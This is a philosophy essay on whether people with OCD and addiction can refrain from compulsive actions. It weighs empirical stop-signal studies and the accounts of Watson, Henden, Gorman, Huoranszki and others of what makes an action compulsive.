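Other writers use a cruder test. They argue that Ruth would stop washing if someone held a gun to her head and told her to, so she must have been able to stop all along. The economist Bryan Caplan uses this reasoning to argue that mental illness consists of unusual preferences and doesn't constrain what people can do. Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, replies that we can learn almost nothing from the test about the conditions in which people with OCD actually lose control.

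Another problem with the test is that the gun may change the person being tested. Firing a pistol beside the bed of Capes's sleeping pianist would wake her, and she could then play the piano, but it wouldn't follow that she could have played while asleep. In the same way, the sight of a gun might make Ruth forget the door handle and give her a power to stop that she lacked a moment before, which makes the ability hard to test by experiment. *Craving and Control* (2023) makes a related point about the law, arguing that common tests of self-control overestimate how far people are responsible because they don't allow for effects on whatever gives a person self-control.

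The objection is weaker when the incentive is small. A ten-pound voucher is unlikely to transform anyone's state of mind. If it were enough to get Ruth to leave the sink, we would have good reason to think she could have left without it.

### One urge and a hundred urges

Sripada holds that a person with OCD can readily control any one obsessive thought or urge, for instance by redirecting her attention or holding back a movement, which gives critics of the refraining requirement less support than they might expect. But such thoughts and urges come dozens or hundreds of times a day, for months on end. Controlling them is unpleasant and uses mental capacities that she needs for planning and solving problems. Eventually the burden becomes too great and her control falters.

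Pickard gives a similar account of relapse in addiction, drawing on other work by Sripada. Self-control depends on mental processes that sometimes go wrong, so the more often a person has to use them, the more likely she is to fail at some point. She can therefore relapse without her cravings building up until they overwhelm her. If someone has a hundred urges a day and a 95% chance of resisting each, regardless of what happened with the others, her chance of getting through the day without giving in is about 0.6%.

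So it may be practically inevitable that Ruth will wash too much today, yet still possible for her to avoid any particular wash. Steward's account of action also allows this. The refraining requirement is about particular actions, so if Sripada is right, Ruth's case is not a counterexample to it, though we would still have excellent reason to sympathize with her.

I doubt Sripada's claim that none of these urges is particularly hard to control by itself, though. It comes from a general theory of self-control, not from measurements of urges in OCD, and it is difficult to reconcile with descriptions of patients whose anxiety rises and eventually becomes intractable when they try to resist. Urges might also become harder to resist over the course of a day. If hours of effort can exhaust a person's capacity for control, she might be unable to resist an urge at midnight that she could have resisted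 at breakfast. But the burdens that Sripada describes are unpleasant effort and less time for other thinking. These seem to give her better and better reasons to stop resisting, rather than exhaust her capacity for control, and she could have those reasons while still being able to resist.

### Stopping a button press

Psychologists can measure more directly how well people stop. In a stop-signal task, someone presses a button as fast as she can whenever a symbol appears. On some trials, a signal follows a fraction of a second later, meaning she should not press. The later the signal comes, the harder it is to stop. The computer usually lengthens the delay after each success and shortens it after each failure, so that each person stops on about half of these trials. Researchers then use the delays and the person's normal reaction times to estimate how long she takes to stop.

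People with OCD tend to be a little slower to stop. *Increased functional connectivity between presupplementary motor area and inferior frontal gyrus* reports an average stopping time of 263 milliseconds for patients and 240 for healthy people, a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. In *“Actor-critic” dichotomous hyperactivation and hypoconnectivity in obsessive–compulsive disorder*, the averages were 273 and 244 milliseconds, a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations that wasn't statistically significant among 40 participants. *Is impaired response inhibition independent of symptom dimensions in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) found that 42 unmedicated patients took significantly longer to stop than 42 healthy people.

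*Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* cites a meta-analysis by Mar and colleagues that found that patients were consistently slower. Morein-Zamir and Anholt describe the typical effect as medium, with a lot of overlap between patients and healthy people. If the difference is half a standard deviation and the scores follow a bell curve, about three in ten patients stop faster than the average healthy person.

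A delay of 20 or 30 milliseconds can't explain why someone stays at a sink for twenty-five minutes. Slow stopping doesn't seem to be enough to produce compulsions. *Obsessive‐compulsive disorder*, a review of research on the condition, reports that patients' close relatives also have difficulty stopping, even when they don't have the disorder. In the study with averages of 263 and 240 milliseconds, patients with more severe symptoms weren't significantly slower than those with milder ones. Morein-Zamir and Anholt add that slow stopping could result from OCD, since stress and the effort of coping with obsessions may leave patients with less attention for the task.

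A normal score wouldn't show that Ruth could leave the sink, however. In the laboratory people get a signal to stop, whereas Ruth has to decide for herself when to stop. She also has to go on refraining afterward, which may be harder. And people taking the test don't dread what will happen if they don't press the button. Morein-Zamir and Anholt describe how someone who fears for her family may be unable to refrain from checking electrical sockets at home, yet have no difficulty elsewhere. Her general ability to stop a movement is intact, so testing it won't show whether she can refrain from checking at home.

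Some researchers have tried to make the task more relevant to OCD. In one experiment that Morein-Zamir and Anholt discuss, patients had to hold back responses to words, some of which related to obsessions. They did worse than healthy people whatever the words were about, although they were especially slow to switch away from words related to obsessions. Even this task is limited, because reading about dirt is much less frightening than touching it.

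### Difficulty, cost and inability

When Ruth says "I can't", she may mean that leaving the sink would take enormous effort. She may mean that she could leave, but would be so distressed all afternoon that washing is the lesser evil. Or she may mean that nothing she could do at that moment would get her away from the sink. Her washing is unavoidable only in the last case. *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy and Science of Addiction* draws a similar distinction for drugs. Resisting a strong desire may take sustained effort, and sometimes a person may be justified in not resisting, but "this is not the same as irresistibility".

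Some philosophers nevertheless compare compulsion to coercion, with the threat of unbearable distress in place of a robber's gun. Henden and colleagues doubt that the distress is usually so bad. In their example, your child will go hungry for two weeks if you part with your money. Most people would still think it unreasonable to expect you to defy an armed robber, but they would be much less ready to excuse you if a compulsion to shop led you to spend the money on things you don't need.

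That may be right about shopping, but it is less convincing for OCD. A patient who half believes that her child will die unless she finishes a ritual is somewhat like the robber's victim. But the comparison doesn't help a critic of the refraining requirement much. If refusing is too terrible to choose, it is still an option, which is what Alvarez says about threats.

It can also be hard to tell difficulty from inability. *Testing and Refining Marc Lewis’s Critique of the Brain Disease Model* describes Anke Snoek's idea of a "duress stage" in addiction, in which people still have a choice, but their values and the self-control techniques available to them have little effect on their behaviour. If someone wants to stop for the sake of everything she cares about, uses every technique she knows and still carries on, saying that she had a choice doesn't explain how she could have stopped.

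### What would show that someone couldn't refrain

An obvious test of whether a person can refrain is whether she fails when she tries as hard as she can. Gary Watson, whose argument Pickard discusses, thinks this test doesn't work for desires. If you push a slab of stone with all your strength and it doesn't budge, you can't move it. But you can't put everything you have into resisting your own desire, because part of you wants to give in. Watson therefore doubts that any desire is irresistible.

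I think this gets things the wrong way round. If Ruth's dread keeps her from trying wholeheartedly to leave, that may be part of what makes her unable to leave, in the way that Alan's terror keeps him from even choosing to pick up a spider. Alfred Mele's account, which Pickard also mentions, avoids the problem by requiring that the person have an effective strategy for resisting that meets certain conditions on her knowledge, motivation and ability to act. A technique that Ruth has never heard of, or can't bring herself to use, doesn't help her at the sink.

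Researchers could look for cases like this by asking patients to record their urges for several months, noting how strong each one was, whether they tried to resist and what happened. (Addiction researchers already collect reports of craving in daily life.) If a patient often held out against moderate urges but never against those above a certain strength, however hard she tried, this would suggest a limit to what she could do. Researchers could also offer modest rewards for resisting, since someone who gives in because resisting doesn't seem worth it should hold out more often when the reward goes up. If a reward helped her resist moderate urges but made no difference to the strongest ones, inability would be the better explanation for her giving in to those.

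The researchers would also have to check that she had no other way to avoid acting on the urge, such as leaving the house before it peaked. They would most naturally study people with severe OCD that no ordinary treatment has helped, some of whom go on to have deep brain stimulation. Neither treatment trials nor stop-signal tasks provide this kind of evidence, so they do not settle whether the strongest urges are ever irresistible in the moment.

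Even if patients always failed to resist their urges, Alvarez might not accept that they were unable to. She could say of their strongest urges what she says of unendurable pain, that people always choose to give in. But then nothing patients did could count against her view, and it would be hard to see how their success in therapy could support it.

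## What makes an action compulsive

Even if people with OCD could always resist their urges, Ruth's fifteen minutes at the sink would still look compulsive, and her colleague's quick rinse would not. Pickard might say that this appearance is misleading, since, according to Vazard, she thinks there is no compulsion, only impaired control, weak will and hard choices. Most philosophers who write about compulsion want to keep the concept, so they have to explain what makes an action compulsive.

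### Watson's three drinkers

On the traditional view, a person acts compulsively when an irresistible desire moves her. Gary Watson raised a problem for this view in a 1977 paper, using an example quoted in Hieronymi's *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* (2007). A woman takes a drink that will leave her unfit to meet some of her obligations. If she is reckless, she knows this and thinks the drink is worth it. If she is weak-willed, she judges that she shouldn't drink but drinks anyway. If she is compulsive, she makes the same judgement, but her desire to drink is irresistible.

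Watson asks why the weak-willed woman didn't resist if, as seems obvious, she could have and the compulsive woman couldn't. Perhaps she decided that resisting wasn't worth the effort, but then she changed her mind about what is best and is closer to being reckless. Perhaps she underestimated the effort, but that is a miscalculation, not weakness. If she wanted to resist, knew what it would take and still drank, it starts to look as though she couldn't resist either.

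If the weak-willed woman was unable to resist her drink, she is a counterexample to the refraining requirement, because she takes the drink intentionally. Weakness of will is far more common than OCD, so such counterexamples would be common.

Watson's own solution is to compare people with a social standard. A weak-willed person has less self-control than we normally expect of one another, while a compulsive person has a desire she couldn't resist even with a normal amount. Hieronymi compares this to writing a hymn for the range of an average congregation, so that nobody has to reach notes only a few can sing.

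By this standard Ruth probably washes compulsively, because most people would give in to a dread as strong as hers at its worst. It doesn't matter whether somebody with extraordinary self-control would hold out. But the verdict then depends on what other people are like. If schools taught children to resist dread, and nearly everyone became good at it, Ruth's washing would change from compulsive to weak-willed even though nothing about her or her washing had changed. That may be acceptable in a theory of what we can reasonably demand of people, but it is odd in a theory of what is going on when Ruth washes.

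In *Rational Capacities*, Michael Smith tries to defend the more natural view that the weak-willed woman could have resisted. He relies on the difference between lacking a capacity and having one but failing to exercise it. As Hieronymi explains, he starts with John, who fails to think of the answer to a question during a philosophical argument. In one version, John later learns the answer from some papers. In another, it comes to him on the drive home, and he is annoyed because he knew it all along. John could have answered at the time only in the second version.

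On Michael Smith's account, the second John could have answered the question because he would have answered many slightly different versions of it, put in different words or at a different moment. Some common feature of his mind also has to explain these successes, so that they aren't flukes. Similarly, a weak-willed drinker would have refused the drink in many situations slightly different from her own, whereas a compulsive drinker wouldn't have.

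This separates the two women, but it may not satisfy a defender of the refraining requirement. John had the capacity to answer, but the answer didn't come to him, and it isn't clear that he could have done anything just then to change that. Capes could say that John had the general ability to answer but lacked the ability to do so at that moment. If the same is true of the weak-willed drinker, she drank intentionally even though she couldn't refrain at that moment.

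Watson later moved away from appealing to irresistible desires. In his lecture notes *Addiction II*, Holton (2009) reports Watson's suggestion that some of an addicted person's thinking may be compulsive, rather than the action. This fits OCD rather well, because people don't choose their obsessions and often fail when they try to suppress them. But it doesn't explain the washing. Ruth might be unable to get rid of a thought of contamination and still be able to put her hands in her pockets instead of washing them.

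### Henden on habits that survive effort

Henden (2013), in *Addictive actions*, argues that addicts act compulsively even though they are able to refrain. He begins with how differently weakness and compulsion feel. J. L. Austin described helping himself to two segments of ice cream at a college dinner, against his better judgement, and noted that people often give in to temptation calmly. Austin didn't try to stop himself, whereas addicts often try hard and fail. Henden asks what kind of motivation can persist despite such sincere effort.

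Henden's answer depends on separating desires from inclinations. To desire something is to see it as good in some way. An inclination is more like the beginning of an action, which a familiar place or object can set off whether or not the person sees any good in acting. Henden draws on the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, who found that the brain processes behind "wanting" a drug can operate independently of those behind "liking" it. In one experiment he cites, former addicts gave themselves injections of morphine or cocaine significantly more often than injections of a placebo, although the drug doses were too weak to feel.

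According to Henden, a person does something compulsively if and only if three conditions hold:

1. It belongs to a pattern of behaviour that she regularly goes through in characteristic circumstances.
2. Inclinations to do it drive her to do it.
3. She would carry on even if she wanted to refrain and had no desire to do it, judged that she had better reasons to refrain, and made an effort that would be enough for a normal person with equally strong desires and inclinations.

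Henden takes the comparison with a normal person from Watson but uses it differently. On his account, a compulsive agent fails to refrain with ordinary effort but would succeed with greater effort. If he is right, compulsive acts can be intentional without threatening the refraining requirement, since the agent always had the power to refrain.

We might then ask why she doesn't make the greater effort, given how much she stands to lose. *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy and Science of Addiction* raises a similar objection to weakening "irresistible" to "difficult to resist". It argues that an irresistible desire would explain why people keep using drugs despite terrible consequences, but that difficulty alone doesn't. Henden suggests that repeated attempts may tire a person out, so that each urge takes more effort to resist than the last one led her to expect, or that repeated failure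 may lower her expectations, so that she tries less hard without realising it.

These suggestions are plausible, but they cast doubt on Henden's claim that she is able to refrain. He assumes that ability roughly depends on what a person would do if she tried harder. This is similar to the conditional analysis, which wrongly implies that Alan can pick up the spider because he would if he chose to. We also need to know whether she could have tried harder. Perhaps she couldn't have, if exhaustion or a hidden loss of confidence limited her effort.

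Henden cites the success of exposure therapy as evidence that patients could refrain all along. But a patient who can put off washing when a therapist is present may not have been able to do so alone.

His account fits some handwashers better than others. He says that people with OCD often have no idea why they wash and see nothing of value in it, which is partly why he counts their washing as compulsive. But the young mother who washes exactly eight times sees value in it, because it calms her. If she lost every desire to wash, including the desire to wash to calm down, she would presumably stop. If so, she doesn't meet the third condition, and her washing isn't compulsive on his account.

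Henden could say that she wants calm and doesn't want to wash, but that seems strained, because a man who takes an aspirin for a headache wants to take it, even if he dislikes the taste. And if Vazard is right that people with OCD can't leave routine actions to habit, a theory that models compulsions on habits will have trouble explaining many of them.

### Gorman on acting to be rid of a desire

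Gorman, in *What is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, focuses on the agent's aims rather than on effort or ability. Suppose Sam plans to study for an exam, thinks studying is best and cares about it, but goes to a party anyway. Some theories hold that an action is a person's own only if it fits her plans, or her values, or the desire she most wants to act on. These theories imply that going to the party isn't Sam's own action, which seems wrong, since going shows something about what she is like.

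Perhaps she cares about parties too. But Gorman also imagines that Sam stays in and starts pacing around her room on a whim. She doesn't care about pacing, and it need not be connected with anything she does care about. Her pacing is still an ordinary lapse. Gorman concludes that very little approval is enough to make a lapse the agent's own. If Sam thought about it at the time, she would give some weight to acting on her desire, for some purpose other than getting rid of it.

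A compulsive agent most wants to do one thing but does another, either because of the force of a desire or to make that desire go away. On this view, someone who straightens a row of books only to get rid of the urge to straighten them is acting compulsively, even though she may have been able to leave them alone.

Ruth, by contrast, has a further purpose, since she wants the contamination off her skin, and she would probably give that purpose some weight if she stopped to think. So if she most wants to be back at her desk, she is weak-willed by Gorman's definition. The definition also implies, awkwardly, that the more seriously she takes the contamination, the less compulsive she is.

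Gorman partly anticipates this. Philosophers use "compulsion" more narrowly than clinicians, and the typical person who keeps checking her oven may not be acting against her will. She may believe her building will burn down and that it will be her fault. Gorman adds that people who don't count as compulsive in the narrow sense may have other excuses, so Ruth needn't be to blame. This is a fair defence of a theory of responsibility, but the theory still leaves out a large share of what clinicians call compulsions. Gorman suggests that Tourette syndrome may supply better examples than OCD.

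In one such example, a woman with Tourette syndrome has an urge to say a slur but feels no hostility towards the people it insults. With some effort she could hold it back until nobody can hear, but waiting would be uncomfortable, so she says it now. Gorman thinks she isn't responsible for the slur in the way a bigot would be, though she may be responsible for not waiting. He reasons the same way about a person who scratches an itch during a solemn ceremony where everyone must keep still.

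It seems strange to call scratching an itch compulsive, as Gorman admits, but the example helps clarify the claim that compulsive acts are "non-agential". The person at the ceremony scratches on purpose, for an obvious reason, and could easily have kept still. "Non-agential" must therefore mean that the act doesn't express the agent's own outlook, rather than that it is unintentional, since a person can do something intentionally that expresses very little about her.

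### Huoranszki on misjudging one's own abilities

Huoranszki (2011), in *Weakness and compulsion*, defends the common-sense idea that compulsive people can't choose what they do, but he doesn't attribute this inability to the strength of their desires. He thinks Watson was wrong to treat both weakness and compulsion as the result of a conflict between motives. On his view, the compulsive person, unlike the weak-willed one, has no desire to do what she does. She can't control her actions by choosing because she has a distorted view of what she can do.

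This account makes sense of Ruth's "I can't". People choose among the things they think they can do, so someone who is sure that a door is locked won't decide to leave by it. Locke's man believed he could leave the room when he couldn't. Ruth may be in the opposite position, able to do what she is convinced she can't. The account also fits exposure therapy, in which patients learn that they can tolerate more than they thought.

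Some of the beliefs that psychologists associate with OCD are also about abilities. Jared Smith's dissertation on OCD quotes a questionnaire in which people rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "Having violent thoughts means I will lose control and become violent". The young mother who is terrified by the thought of strangling her daughter may well believe something like this, and if so she underestimates her control over herself. But somebody could accept another of the statements, "For me, not preventing harm is as bad as causing harm", and wash for hours because of it, while having an accurate view of her own abilities.

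A patient halfway through treatment is a harder case for Huoranszki. She has left the sink several times and knows she can, but tonight she washes for an hour anyway. If compulsion consists in a distorted view of her abilities, tonight's washing isn't compulsive, although it looks and feels just like last month's. The claim that she has no desire to wash also faces the same difficulty as Henden's account, since she wants the relief that washing brings.

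The table compares the accounts on two cases. In the first, Ruth washes to get rid of contamination. She could leave the sink only with an effort far beyond what most people could manage, and she believes she can't leave at all. In the second, Clare has decided to go to bed but washes only to silence an urge, which she knows she could easily put off.

| What makes an action compulsive | Is Ruth's washing compulsive? | Is Clare's? |
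|---|---|---|
| The agent can't resist her desire | no | no |
| Normal self-control wouldn't be enough (Watson) | yes | no |
| It belongs to a habit that would survive the loss of desire and an ordinary effort (Henden) | only if she would wash without wanting to | no |
| The agent acts only to be rid of the desire (Gorman) | no | yes |
| The agent misjudges her own abilities and doesn't want to do it (Huoranszki) | only if wanting relief isn't wanting to wash | no |

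Watson's account compares Ruth with other people and reaches the conclusion about her that most clinicians would expect. Each of the accounts based only on her own psychology relies on a feature that many compulsions have but hers may lack.

### Handy the handwasher

Compulsive washing has also served as a test case for Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, which requires that an agent's own reasons-responsive mechanism produce her action. Jared Smith explains how little responsiveness they require. In their example, Mr Brown takes a drug called Plezu, which makes him euphoric and extremely lethargic. He sees many good reasons to stop, but would stop only if he knew that his next dose would kill him. Fischer and Ravizza think this is enough because "reactivity is all of a piece", so if whatever moves Brown can respond to one reason, it can respond to any.

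Michael McKenna, a philosopher who works on free will, invented Handy to show that Fischer and Ravizza's standard is too weak. Handy has an extreme compulsion to wash. One day he gets his hands dirty and washes them, which looks like a sensible response to a good reason. But he would also have washed them if they were clean and he had seen a garbage truck or heard somebody whisper "germ". He would have done it even if it meant breathing poisonous gas. He would stop only for something dire, such as a threat to his child's life. So he responds to at least one strong reason, as Brown does, and seems to meet the standard, but McKenna thinks he obviously doesn't wash freely.

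Alfred Mele had made a similar objection using the example of Fred, whose agoraphobia keeps him at home on the day of his daughter's wedding, although he would leave if the house were on fire. It seems harsh to infer from this that Fred had enough control to be responsible for missing the wedding, and Mele proposes a stricter test for reactivity.

Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand. Their example is Jennifer, who treats a ticket price of $100 as a reason not to go to a show but doesn't treat $101 as one. This pattern is baffling, and it makes us doubt whether she can be responsible for her decisions about the tickets. Jared Smith points out that McKenna doesn't say enough about Handy to apply this test. Handy's washing is at least intelligible if seeing the garbage truck makes him think of germs drifting towards him.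 But if he thinks the truck has nothing to do with his hands and washes them anyway, it is hard to see how he meets the requirement.

Jared Smith's wider complaint is that philosophers use people with OCD merely to illustrate their arguments, and describe them too thinly to learn anything from them. A. J. Ayer, for example, wrote of a compulsion that made him get up and walk across the room whether he wanted to or not, which sounds more like a seizure than OCD. Another philosopher paraphrases a woman who said she was almost completely in control of her cleaning, then concludes that she wasn't, without quoting her. Philosophers also keep returning to washing and excessive moral scruples, and say little about insight, which is how far patients recognise that their fears are probably untrue.

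Fuller descriptions do make a difference. Jared Smith quotes a woman who flicks a light switch off and on for ten or fifteen minutes. She worries that the switch might be stuck between positions and start a fire, though she knows this doesn't make sense. Once, the switch began to smoke. Smith also discusses Dr S, who was driving to an important exam when it struck him that he might have hit somebody without noticing. He turned back and searched the roadside, broke off to take the exam, and then went back to search again.

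Dr S could evidently postpone his checking for a good reason, and Jared Smith thinks most people with OCD are reactive enough to reasons to have guidance control. Their trouble is that they see too many reasons, or give some too much weight. The memoirist J. J. Keeler heard on the news that a driver who had caused a fatal crash might not have known about it. Most viewers would soon have forgotten this, but Keeler took it as a reason to worry on every journey.

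This amounts to another account of compulsion, which places the fault in recognising reasons rather than in responding to them. It describes Dr S and Keeler well. It is less convincing for people who arrange and count things, since Jared Smith himself notes that they rarely have an accompanying belief. It also needs more to distinguish Keeler from a very cautious driver, who sees dangers everywhere too but doesn't go back to look for bodies.

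Handy and the gun to Ruth's head are both poor evidence of whether anyone could refrain on an ordinary day. Dr S is better evidence because he stopped for an ordinary exam while he still had the worry.

### Whether the strongest desire always wins

Much of the appeal of the idea of an irresistible desire comes from picturing desires as forces. On this picture, a person has several desires of different strengths at any moment, and the strongest produces her action. Ruth washes because her desire to be clean is stronger than her desire to be at her desk, and her colleague goes back to work because his desire to be at his desk is stronger.

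If this picture is right, it doesn't help define compulsion, because everyone always acts on her strongest desire, including both Ruth and her colleague. It also explains why Watson's puzzle is so hard to solve. Once we say that the weak-willed woman's desire to drink was stronger than her desire to stay sober, it is difficult to see how she could have done anything but drink.

R. Jay Wallace objects that this view, which he calls a hydraulic conception of desire, leaves no room for deliberation. A person who deliberates assumes that her decision will settle what she does. If the strongest desire produces the action whatever she decides, she might as well wait to see which desire is strongest. Wallace thinks people also have a will, a capacity for choice that their desires don't determine. As Henden describes Wallace's view, a desire tempts us by drawing our attention to its object as something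 pleasant or worth having. It can do this persistently and against our wishes, and still leave us able to choose.

A defender of the strongest-desire picture can reply that deliberation changes how strong our desires are. When Ruth thinks about the work waiting for her, her wish to get back to it may grow until it outweighs the wish to wash. This seems a good answer to the charge that deliberating would be pointless. It is a weaker answer to Wallace's underlying worry, because Ruth still seems only to influence which desire is strongest, rather than to decide for herself what to do.

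Wallace's alternative also has a problem. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) explains that such a will must be able to work independently of judgement, because people sometimes act against their better judgement, and that people must be able to exercise it with more or less strength, because they are sometimes weak. But if the will has a strength, we can ask whether it was strong enough to resist a particular desire, and we are again treating action as the result of a contest of forces, with the will as one of them.

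The strongest-desire picture is also hard to test. If the only way to find out which of Ruth's desires was strongest is to see what she did, the claim that she acted on the strongest can't be false and explains nothing. Someone could instead measure strength by, say, how intense the desire feels or how much the person would give up to satisfy it. But by measures like these, people sometimes seem to act on the weaker desire, as when a frightened patient in exposure therapy refrains from washing her hands.

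Wallace's view would suit Alvarez, because it allows a choice to be up to the agent however strong her desires are. It also encourages the idea that Ruth needs to deliberate more and take firmer control of what she does, which people with OCD have usually already tried.

### When more control means less freedom

The philosopher Sanneke de Haan, with Erik Rietveld and Damiaan Denys, argued in the 2015 essay *Being free by losing control* that people with OCD may exercise too much conscious control over what they do. The more closely someone watches herself lock a door, the less natural the action feels, and the less it feels like her own. According to Vazard, they think this reliance on conscious control itself reduces patients' sense of agency.

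Vazard cites other researchers who have suggested that people with OCD associate effort with responsibility. If that is right, locking the door casually would feel negligent to them even when the door was obviously locked, so they would put in effort for its own sake.

De Haan, Rietveld, Denys and a colleague also interviewed 18 people whose OCD had been treated with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to a particular area of the brain. Doctors normally judge the treatment by how much obsessions and compulsions decline, but patients also described feeling stronger and more confident, and doing things without reflecting on them first. De Haan and her colleagues think many of these changes arise because patients' anxiety and tension give way to a basic trust in the world and in their own abilities.

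These patients had typically spent years trying to control their thoughts and actions, but after the treatment they seem to have felt freer while controlling less. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that acting freely means consciously choosing everything one does. It also gives some support to Huoranszki, since people who come to rely on their abilities may be correcting a distorted view of those abilities.

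The interviews don't establish that too much control caused the trouble. Stimulation may have reduced the patients' anxiety directly, and people who are less anxious have less reason to watch themselves. In that case the constant monitoring was a symptom, and giving it up by an act of will might not have helped. Eighteen people's descriptions of their own recovery aren't enough to show whether the anxiety or the monitoring eased first. The patients also had unusually severe OCD, so their experience may not be typical.

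Vazard also distinguishes three kinds of control: being able to stop what one is doing, being able to adjust it to circumstances, and paying attention to it. The young mother attends closely to her washing but may be unable to stop. An impulsive shoplifter might have just as much difficulty stopping and hardly notice what he is doing. Vazard therefore places compulsive and impulsive people at opposite ends of a scale of attention, although both describe themselves as out of control.

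So when de Haan and her colleagues recommend less control, they needn't be recommending less power to refrain. A recovered patient can rinse her hands once and walk away, which Ruth finds impossible. The recovered patient has more power to refrain than she used to, partly because she no longer supervises every movement.

A person's motive is also separate from her ability to refrain. The young mother washes for a purpose of her own, but wishes she didn't have the fear behind it. Clare has little interest in clean hands and could easily have gone to bed. Both wash intentionally, and we can't tell from how each feels about her motive, or how carefully she washed, whether she could have refrained. If a clinician told us only that a patient's washing was compulsive, we would have to ask what happened when she tried to stop.
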